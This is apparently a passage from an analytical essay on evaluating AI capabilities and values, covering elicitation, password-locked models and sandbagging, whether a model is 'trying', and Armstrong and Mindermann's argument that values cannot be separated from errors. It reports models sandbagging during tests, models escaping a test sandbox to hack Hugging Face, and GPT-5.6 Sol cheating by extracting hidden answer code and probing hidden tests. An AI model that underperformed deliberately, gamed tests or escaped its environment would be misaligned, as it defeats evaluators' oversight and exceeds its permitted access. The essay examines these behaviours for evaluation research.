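When a spurious failure occurs in the final test, the evaluators can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch it and carry on, or count the run as a success. Real failures that they could not fix during development still count as failures in the score. For failures that involve tradeoffs, they can either patch the failure every time or look for a general fix on the development set and accept any that remain.

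The standard of error here is the highest score the agent could expect within its budget. A failure is spurious if the agent aims at something significantly different, gets the formatting wrong, or doesn't know today's date. This makes sense for measuring ability, because all three lower the score without showing a lack of skill. But someone who wants to know what a model values would be much more interested in the agent with a different aim. In METR's usage, a "spurious" failure is one that is uninformative about ability, which doesn't imply that the agent made a mistake by its own standards.

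The same difference shows up in how METR identifies spurious failures, the ones that come from an agent's dispositions. An attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct them, and they mostly go in one direction. An agent that always assumes the task should be easier than it is has a spurious failure, while one that misjudges what the task requires, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, has a real one. With people, we often excuse scattered errors as slips but become suspicious when they all go one way, as when a cashier's mistakes always favour the shop. This is compatible with METR's approach because a consistent bias is usually easy to train away, which makes it weak evidence about ability, though it may be good evidence about inclination.

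Whether the coding model's failures count as spurious or real depends on how they are described. The three omissions that remained after the earlier tests resemble an agent submitting its answer unchecked, which is a spurious failure. If the model left out the scan because it lost track of the instruction, they also resemble forgetting the goal, which is listed as a real failure. The reminder that fixed the omissions is evidence that they were spurious, provided it also works on other tasks. But both labels concern what it takes to fix the omissions, so neither settles whether the model cared about the scan.

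METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three types are natural groups. METR's *autonomy evals guide* adds that the procedure can underestimate a model when evaluators overlook limits that further work would easily fix, and overestimate it when they wrongly dismiss failures as spurious.

### Recovering skills that researchers have locked

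One way to test an elicitation method is to hide an ability in a model and see whether the method recovers it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They knew the ability was there because the models performed well when given the password. They then tried to recover it without the password, mainly by fine-tuning. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence.

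When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one subject also recovered performance on others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, the locked models overtook that model but often remained well short of what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers without showing it examples. This usually worked when the locked model already produced some correct answers. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. These limits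 are worrying for tests of dangerous abilities, since a model may become more capable than the people who would have to write the demonstrations.

It is unclear how far these results apply to natural failures. The researchers had installed most of the locks by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may easily undo them. On the toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training could also be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data. The hidden skills may also have been unusually easy to elicit because the researchers had just trained the models in them. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate hiding.

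The experiments date from 2024 and used models with about 7 billion parameters. Researchers have since tried to build harder tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training easily unlock the earlier models, so a method may succeed on them only because the lock was weak. If a method works nine times out of ten on such models, an evaluator can't assume it will work as often on a more capable one.

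### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Results from the locked models suggest that counting training examples is the wrong way to judge whether testers have taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. The models could already answer MMLU questions, but it took hundreds of examples to bring that ability out, while one program could be enough for coding. A program gives the model more information because it shows what to do at every line, while an MMLU example shows only which option to choose from a short list.

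Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model takes from its training examples. Just before the model trains on each example, the tester records how badly it predicted the answer, in bits. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/2, the cost is 1 bit; at a probability of 1/4 it is 2 bits. After training, the tester measures the average cost of new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is the total of the differences:

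*EDL = (c₁ − L) + (c₂ − L) + … + (cₙ − L)*

Here *c₁* and *cₙ* are the model's losses on the first and last examples, each measured just before the model trained on that example, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the answers in the training data are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new cases, and the EDL is about zero however long the training lasts.

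Suppose testers train two models to predict whether a code change requires a scan. Both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits, which corresponds to assigning a probability of about 93% to the right answer.

- The first model sees eight examples. Its costs are 1, 0.6 and 0.3 bits, and then 0.1 bits for each of the other five, which makes 2.4 bits in total. Subtracting 8 × 0.1 gives an EDL of 1.6 bits.
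- The second model sees 1,000 examples at an average cost of 0.6 bits, or 600 bits in total. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 gives an EDL of 500 bits.

Both models would show the same improvement on a test given before and after training, but the second took in about 300 times as much information as the first. The second probably had to learn how to tell the changes apart, while the first probably already could.

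Donoway and colleagues describe typical patterns but don't give a cutoff. When training reveals an ability the model already has, each additional example tends to add less information than the one before. When training teaches a new ability, the information per example may rise at first, because some tasks have several parts and the model can't generalise until it has seen most of them.

They also preview experiments from a companion paper. Testers often save money by adjusting only a small set of a model's parameters, but this performs worse than full fine-tuning once the training has to store too much information in each adjusted parameter. The limit was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per adjusted parameter when training revealed an existing ability and more than 1 bit when it taught a new one. Teaching the model a related skill first, such as multiplication in a different notation, cut the limit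 for a new ability by a factor of 10 to 100, so the training behaved as if it were revealing an existing ability. This is good evidence that the measure reflects what the model already knows. So far, though, it applies only to training on demonstrations, and the figures depend on the training method.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much training can store by adjusting only a few parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. It is hard to see how a complex new skill could fit in so little space, so in those cases most of the skill was presumably there before training.

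Even so, a low figure doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because simple skills take little information to teach. For example, someone who had never heard of carrying in addition might learn it from one sentence.

A little training may also just show the model what the testers want. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and that one example may be enough to show a model which kind of response the task requires. The 1.6 bits in the first case above may similarly have specified which changes the testers wanted scanned, in which case the model failed earlier because it lacked that information.

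### Underperforming on purpose

The obstacles discussed so far, such as a scanner crashing, don't depend on whether anyone is testing the model. But in strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, the model deliberately scores below its ability, and it may do so only when it believes it is being tested. If an elicitation method overcomes ordinary obstacles nine times out of ten, an evaluator therefore can't assume it will work as often against sandbagging.

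The experiments on recovery use models that researchers have instructed or trained to underperform. In the password experiments, fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered the ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model whose builders altered its internal workings as well as its answers, assuming this would make the ability harder to recover. The paper reports that a simple technique partly recovers the suppressed ability in its locked models without demonstrations or further training. Partial recovery shows that the original score was too low, but not how much more the model could do.

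A failed attempt to recover a hidden ability is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that training a model to hide an ability may instead destroy it, leaving testers nothing to find. Researchers who build a password-locked model can use the password to check whether the ability is still there. Evaluators have no such check when they suspect that a model has learned to underperform without anyone intending it.

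METR expects success rates to fall fairly smoothly as tasks get harder, and treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign that something may be wrong with the elicitation. This check would miss a model that hides its ability evenly by imitating a weaker one.

For the error problem, treating failure as incapacity does the most damage in this case. Suppose the coding model could find the files in the three tasks but behaves as if it couldn't whenever it is under test. An evaluator following the four-step procedure would record an incapacity and remove these omissions from the evidence about what the model values. But if the model was aiming for a low score, it succeeded, and the evaluator has discarded some of the best evidence about its aims.

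### Is an upper bound enough?

A developer could reply that a decision about release requires only an upper bound on risk, not an answer to any of this. An upper bound here means reasonable confidence that nobody will get more than a certain level of performance out of the model. METR's guidelines are explicit about this purpose. The score should represent what people could achieve with plausible further work, and evaluators declare that any safety margin they add is large enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases the level of effort on what a motivated bad actor would do. If such a person could teach the model a dangerous skill with a thousand examples, it hardly matters whether the model already had the skill.

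For misuse, I think this reply is largely right, as long as the developer can estimate what attackers will be able to do and the margin is wide enough to cover a model that underperforms on purpose. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the DeepMind paper leaves open how much effort is right. But it makes sense to err on the high side, because overestimating a dangerous ability usually leads to some delay or unnecessary precautions, while underestimating it could be disastrous.

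The reply leaves open what the model is inclined to do with its abilities. CSIS makes the general point that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, and vice versa. Its main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. An accurate bound on the models' hacking skills could have warned OpenAI that they were able to do this, but OpenAI would have needed evidence about their propensities to predict that they would.

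An evaluator also can't safely use the bound as evidence about the model's values. Before concluding that a model skipped a scan because it gave the scan little weight, the evaluator has to show that the model could have run it at the time. That requires a lower bound on the model's ability before any further training. A cautious risk estimate errs towards overstating that ability, because it credits the model with everything testers could get it to do afterwards. Suppose the coding model finds the files in the three difficult tasks after training on 1,000 examples of file searches. A security team should plan for someone else giving it the same training. But the team shouldn't infer that the model could have run those scans when it first skipped them, let alone that it didn't care about them.

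## What counts as a model trying?

The evaluator attributed three of the coding model's omissions to incapacity because the model could not work out where the relevant files were. That explanation fits a log in which the model searches several folders, opens the wrong files and gives up, but not one in which it writes "scan not needed" without searching. Both logs end without a scan, and that may stay true whatever prompts the testers use. But only the first contains a failed search, so the evaluator can't tell from the second how well the model would have searched.

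Anyone who attributes a failure to incapacity therefore assumes that the model tried. With people this assumption is rarely controversial, since we usually know what a pupil in a mathematics exam is trying to do. With a model, the evaluator needs an account of what counts as trying. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from the old idea that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried.

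### Three requirements and a definition

To test an ability, an evaluator has to choose questions, decide what counts as success on each, and set background conditions such as the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each piece of the output. Harding and Sharadin argue that an account of ability has to meet three requirements to make sense of the results.

An account of ability has to connect it with reliable success, because almost anything can succeed once. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It would occasionally answer a question correctly, but we wouldn't say it is able to answer questions.

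The account must also separate competence from performance, as Chomsky did for speakers of a language. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps that ability in bad light. Similarly, a model may refuse a request but fulfil it after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safety training. The model already had the ability, and the jailbreak changed its performance.

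The remaining requirement is non-coincidence. Suppose Kevin is really sorting the vases by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the most worn. His answers are all correct, but they aren't evidence that he can detect forgeries. Something like this happened with BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, explained much of its success. When they wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

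According to Harding and Sharadin, people who build and test models usually assume that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. The Codex paper's definition of capability, which counts any rewritten prompt that works, is close to this. It deals with unreliable success and with poor conditions, but it lets in coincidence, because a prompt that contains the answer also produces reliable success. Greenblatt and colleagues kept such prompts out by stipulating that a reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. Harding and Sharadin add a condition that explains why those prompts don't count:

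*A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.*

They call an output of this kind "trying", though they don't claim that a model has a will or intends anything. To say that an output is directed at addition is to predict what the model would have produced if the question had been different, so an output can be an attempt at addition even if its answer is wrong.

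### What is 23 + 34?

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a behavioural test. An output is directed at X if it changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to X and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't.

Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. For addition, the numbers matter and the phrasing does not. The evaluator can therefore change 23 to 24 and, separately, replace the plus sign with the word "plus". The same answer might also come from a model that has received an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. The two changes tell these cases apart:

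| What the model received | Output after changing 23 to 24 | Output after changing "+" to "plus" | Is the 57 an attempt at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An instruction to output 57, then the question | 57 | 57 | No, because the numbers make no difference |
| An instruction to output a random number, then the question | Probably a new number | Probably a new number | No, because rewording the question changes the output |

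The evaluator can confirm the diagnosis by testing the rival explanation. If the model that always outputs 57 is repeating a number on request, it should output 62 when the instruction names 62, and still repeat the number when the instruction uses "say" instead of "output".

Harding and Sharadin don't present this simple test as the only way to identify an attempt. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, which leaves nothing irrelevant to vary. It can also be hard to tell how much an evaluator must change a question to be sure the model isn't repeating a memorised answer.

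### Discarding what is not an attempt

With a test for attempts available, Harding and Sharadin propose a procedure in five steps:

1. Decide how to test for X, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to find the outputs that are not directed at X, and throw them away.
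5. If there are conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the questions it attempts, conclude that it can do X. If there are none, conclude that it can't.

The fourth step can greatly change a result. Suppose a model receives 100 requests to write a convincing phishing email. It refuses 60 of them, and 36 of the 40 emails it writes are convincing. Its score over all the requests is 36%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. A company deciding whether criminals could use the model needs the 90% figure. Harding and Sharadin add that when people care how often a model will do something in practice, evaluators should also measure its propensity to try, which is 40% in this example.

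A refusal is the clearest case of a model not trying. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count refusals as successes, but discarding them is more cautious, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may also be bad at writing one.

The distinction also clarifies what elicitation does. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting solved examples in a prompt helps partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They think safety training mostly affects whether a model attempts a task. For instance, it makes a model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but leaves it about as good at doing so when it does try. Their evidence is that such training changes the model relatively little and that a small amount of further training, or a suitable prompt, can undo its effect. If they are right,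 a refusal rate measures propensity almost exclusively.

### A model that never carries

The sum 23 + 34 doesn't involve carrying. A model that never carries, like Smith in the first section, would also answer 57, and it would answer 58 for 24 + 34. But for 27 + 34 it would answer 51 instead of 61. It may have tried to add and failed, or it may have succeeded at a different operation, addition without carrying.

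Read literally, the behavioural test classifies 51 as an attempt at addition, because the output changed when the numbers changed and would stay at 51 if the evaluator asked for "the sum of 27 and 34". The test doesn't require the output to change to the right number, so an evaluator would record a failed addition. But the model also passes the test for addition without carrying, and it never fails at that operation. It would even pass as attempting multiplication, since a product also depends on the numbers.

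Under the definition, the evaluator has to choose whichever of these operations best explains the model's outputs. Harding and Sharadin compare explanations by how well they predict the model's outputs in changed circumstances, and they advise looking for questions on which rival explanations predict different answers. Here, those are sums that need a carry. If every final digit is equally common, 45% of sums of two two-digit numbers need a carry out of the ones column. The hypothesis that the model is adding predicts only the other 55% of its answers, while the hypothesis that it is adding without carrying predicts all of them. By this comparison, adding without carrying is the better explanation, so the model has never attempted an addition.

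Someone who thinks the model is making a mistake can reply that "it is trying to add and always forgets to carry" also predicts every answer. Giving the model more sums won't show whether it has an ordinary aim and a fault or a strange aim and no fault. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour never fully determines the best explanation, and that their test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs under all background conditions. They recommend "appropriate epistemic humility" about such opaque systems.

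Whether a model counts as trying depends on which alternative explanations the evaluator considers. Harding and Sharadin say that a model counts as trying to add if addition explains its outputs better than alternatives such as multiplication, random output or repetition of memorised text. By this test, the model that never carries is trying to add, unless the alternatives include addition without carrying. An evaluator can reasonably leave out that operation, but can't reasonably leave out an ordinary policy such as "run the scan unless the change only touches comments" when judging whether a model is trying to run the scan.

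The choice also affects the measurement of ability. If all the answers are attempts at addition, the model is an unreliable adder with a success rate of 55%. If none of them are, the evaluator has no attempts to score. A careless evaluator might decide answer by answer, treating each missing carry as a sign that the model was doing something else that time. Throwing out those answers would leave only correct ones, and the model would appear to add perfectly. The same method could make any model appear perfect at any task it had done correctly at least once. Harding and Sharadin's procedure prevents this by making the evaluator choose the test beforehand and by allowing that an attempt may fail.

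They also suggest looking inside the model when its behaviour doesn't settle the question. Suppose researchers found that the model works out the carried ten and then loses it before writing the answer. Addition without carrying doesn't use that ten, so the finding would support the view that the model made a mistake. The evidence would be weaker if the aim were vaguer than adding numbers. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match a model's internal workings to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to establish that the model has them, and that such work needs to rest on behaviour. The evaluator would then be back to the behaviour that didn't settle the question.

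Whether a run counts as an attempt can also depend on how the evaluator describes the task. The crash, inability and ignorance left three omissions unexplained. If the task is "run the scan", those runs contain no output directed at it, so the evaluator discards them as non-attempts. If the task is "submit the change as instructed", the same runs are attempts with one step missing, much as Saul's answer was an attempt at addition without the carry. Both descriptions are accurate, and an evaluator measuring ability can choose whichever is useful, but neither is evidence of whether the omission was a slip.

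### Models that cannot try

Philosophers have long analysed ability in terms of conditionals, though by the early 1970s most considered the approach dead. Kittle (2023) recounts its history in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that, in the sense relevant to free will, people can do whatever they would do if they chose to. Later writers replaced "choose" with "try", because people do some things without choosing to and sometimes fail to do what they choose.

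Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1968. In Kittle's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and is unable to try to take any. If he did try, he would succeed, since the bowl is within reach. The conditional is true, yet Larry cannot take the candy. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, gives the similar case of a brainwashed cult member who would leave if she formed the intention to, but cannot form it.

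Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose safety training is so effective that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Their definition would then imply that the model has the ability, but they would want to say that the training had removed it. They doubt that the conditional is definitely true or false in this case, because their notion of trying is so thin. If it is, they would adopt an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), under which an agent has an ability only if some action that would lead to success if tried is "practically available" to it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it.

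Kittle argues that the amendment fails for people. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as practically available if the agent could reasonably conclude in favour of it. But Larry might not know about his phobia, and he could then reasonably conclude in favour of taking a candy and still be unable to try. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids this problem because it refers to probabilities instead of reasonable conclusions.

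This analysis is more vulnerable to Kittle's general complaint. In accounts like these, trying to do something is acting under another description, so saying when an agent is able to try means saying when it is able to act, which is what the analysis was meant to explain. The probability version also needs a threshold for how likely an action must be to count as available. Requiring only a nonzero probability would be too weak, because a language model normally gives some tiny probability to almost any text, and so does UNIFORM. A higher threshold would work, but then the threshold determines what the model can do, and the conditional adds little.

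This is a serious objection to the definition as a theory of ability. It matters less for testing, where the evaluator can set the threshold to suit the test's purpose. If an attacker could make 10,000 tries, for instance, the evaluator should count an action as available even if the model attempts it only once in 1,000 tries. It also helps to say which system the claim is about. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. Perfect safety training might therefore remove an ability from the model that customers use, even though someone with a copy of its parameters could produce another model that has it.

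Evaluators are more likely to meet a practical version of the same difficulty, in which a model makes few attempts or none. If it makes none, evaluators have no failures to count against it, but also no evidence of ability. Jaster analyses ability as a sufficiently high rate of success among the relevant situations in which the agent intends to act. She points out that if there are no such situations, the rate is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. On her account, an agent in that position lacks the ability, but for a model under test, reporting the result as unknown is safer.

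A handful of attempts isn't much better. A model that succeeds only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 tests. The attempts may also be unrepresentative. If a model tries five easy questions and declines 95 hard ones, the evaluator learns very little about its ability on the hard ones. Harding and Sharadin respond that the evidence becomes more reliable as the model tries more of the questions, and that evaluators should be wary of claims about ability when it tries only a narrow range. In those cases, they suggest using evidence from inside the model instead. That is sound advice, but it leaves many evaluations without a clear result, including one of the most prominent of 2026.

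### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which proposed this measure, defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers determine a task's length by timing people with relevant expertise. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, however quickly the model itself works. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

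The measurement ran into trouble because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR uses the word for behaviour that improves a model's result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate of the model's horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

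| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can produce very different figures depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten runs at tasks that take an expert 20 hours. It passes two honestly, fails three honestly and passes five by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20%, which suggests a horizon below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon appears to be longer than 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the five runs with cheating, the rate is 40%, but it is based on half as many runs.

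Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is how often the model completes a task within the rules. A customer who wants a working program gains nothing from one that only passes the tests. But this method may understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on if it had worked honestly. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, and the real comparison could be more favourable to the newer model.

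Counting cheating as success assumes the opposite, that the model could have solved every one of those tasks honestly. Harding and Sharadin's requirement of non-coincidence is a good reason to reject this assumption. Evaluators could check whether a model copied its answer from the extracted source code by planting a wrong answer there. A model that copied would give the planted answer, while one that solved the task itself would be unaffected. The cheating runs do show skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but the tasks were supposed to measure a different skill.

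Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding the runs in their fourth step, since a cheating run is an attempt at something other than the task. This avoids assuming either that the model would have failed or that it would have succeeded. However, the resulting estimate of 71 hours is accurate only if the remaining runs resemble the discarded ones. A model might cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hardest, which would leave the easier runs and make the estimate too high. METR also found that discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This explains why the confidence interval is so wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

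METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do. The estimate of 270 hours is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models, but the highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, because METR counted any run with undetected cheating as an honest success.

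METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is a reasonable approach when the attempts run out, but it means part of the evidence comes from the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

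The figures concern ability, but the cheating is also evidence about what the model was trying to do. If the model misunderstood the rules, it made an ordinary mistake. METR (2025) considered that possibility for earlier models and found that they knew their cheating was not what people wanted. If the same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, its cheating wasn't an ordinary mistake. Alternatively, the model may have been trying to pass the tests, and succeeded. NIST, the American standards agency, describes how this could result from reward hacking, in which training leads a model to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may try to pass them even when its instructions ask it to solve the problem.

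Many of the runs that METR's usual method records as failures succeeded at passing the tests. An evaluator who excludes them from an estimate of ability should therefore keep them in the record of the model's propensities. That record needs to include the prompts and the exact wording of each task, because METR believes both can affect how often a model cheats.

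## Does behaviour settle how much is error and how much is value?

More testing may never be enough to show whether a model failed at its task or succeeded at something else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that even someone who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation couldn't work out what it wants without assuming something about how well it pursues what it wants.

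Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do, usually so that a machine can help them get it. They normally assume that people choose the best action for their purposes, apart from some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer about a person's goals and mistakes together. Their paper is about people, so applying their answer to tests of AI models is an inference, though the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

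### Policies, rewards and planners

The argument uses three terms:

- A policy, π, specifies what the agent does in each situation. It is a complete list of the agent's dispositions.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the agent values it.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, forgetfulness and bias.

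A planner *p* and a reward function *R* together explain an agent's behaviour *π* if *p(R) = π*. The reward function then represents the agent's values, and the agent makes an error whenever the planner picks an action that is worse, as measured by *R*, than the best one available.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any values. Three pairs fit every policy:

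- A perfect optimiser. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always picks the action with the highest reward. The agent never makes a mistake.
- A perfect minimiser. The reward function is the negative of the one above, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. Everything the agent does is a mistake.
- A planner that ignores reward. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless. The agent values nothing, so it cannot fall short of its values.

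The perfect optimiser is a mathematical version of the dispositional view, according to which the coding model did the right thing 100 times out of 100.

A milder ambiguity affects even agents that never make mistakes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, and that doubling all the rewards doesn't change what an agent should do. Knowing the planner doesn't remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding a bonus for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it doesn't change the behaviour of one standard kind of noisy optimiser. But Armstrong and Mindermann regard rescaling as harmless, since it doesn't change the agent's order of preference, and observers can resolve much of the rest by watching an optimal agent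 in enough different environments, though this may not help when the planner is unknown.

Acting on a guess about someone's values could have serious consequences for a machine. Whatever the machine does, under some reward function it cannot rule out, its loss is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity is not enough

The three pairs look contrived, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would dismiss quus for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

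1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short instruction, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the three contrived pairs.
3. The contrived pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes a short instruction. So for every sensible account of someone's values, there is an account of similar complexity on which they have exactly the opposite values and always act against them.

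The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, and how to define "reasonable" is an open problem. Someone could design a language in which the program for the intended pair is a single character. But the argument needs only a few operations to be short, such as finding the largest number in a list or negating a number, and ordinary languages meet that condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also extend the result to measures that penalise slow programs, although for the optimiser and the minimiser they must assume that a planner can read the reward function's code.

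Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the contrived ones, but these steps don't show it. One reason they give is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify by how much, for which goods and for which people. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating values from mistakes.

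This is the weakest part of the argument. The intended pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce an equally complicated policy. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to include the policy, and an observer who accepted only the shortest program would reject them. But an observer who used simplicity to assign probabilities would usually halve the probability for each extra bit. If reversing a pair takes five bits, the account with the opposite values is still 1/32 as probable as the intended one, however much behaviour the observer has seen.

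The reasons for the conjecture concern human psychology, so they apply to language models less easily than the theorem does. Nobody knows whether the shortest description of a language model's behaviour would contain anything like a planner and a reward function.

### The safety check again

In a simpler version of the coding case, the scanner works, the model can find every file, and it still omits the check in 10 tasks out of 100. At least four accounts fit the log:

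| What the model values | How it acts on its values | Status of the ten omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Running the check on every task | Well, but it slips 10% of the time | Errors |
| Running the check, except in those ten situations | Perfectly | Correct actions |
| Running the check only in those ten situations | It always does the opposite of what it values | Errors, as are the 90 checks |
| Nothing | It follows fixed habits | Neither |

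Only the top two are worth taking seriously. Repeating the tasks wouldn't distinguish between them, because a model can be consistently careless about one kind of task.

A formula makes the ambiguity easier to see. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what language models prefer and how imperfectly they act on it at the same time. In their account, a model sometimes has a lapse and picks an option at random. The rest of the time it favours the options it values more, and a number called precision determines how strongly. Leaving out the parts about planning and habit, their rule for a choice between running and skipping the check is:

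*probability of running the check = (1 − ε) × 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)) + ε / 2*

Here ε is the lapse rate, β is the precision, and *d* is how much more the model values running the check than skipping it. A 90% rate could come from a model with very high precision that lapses 20% of the time, if half of its lapses still result in a check. It could also come from a model that never lapses and has a *βd* of about 2.2, which could reflect either a strong preference and low precision or a weak preference and high precision. Abels and colleagues separate preference strength from precision by fixing the overall scale of the preferences, a sensible convention that is not inferred from behaviour.

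Now suppose the evaluator adds a reminder and the model runs the check in all 100 tasks. One explanation is that the reminder reduced inattention, which corresponds to a lower lapse rate or higher precision. Another is that the model values following explicit instructions, so a request to run the check makes running it worth more. For a model that never lapses, tripling the precision has the same effect as tripling *d*. Either change raises the rate from 90% to about 99.9%, which makes a perfect score the most likely result.

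The original instruction was also explicit, so the second explanation needs refining. Perhaps the model gives more weight to requests that come with the task than to standing rules. That would be a fairly ordinary policy for an assistant, but a worrying one if the standing rules are there for safety.

### What elicitation adds

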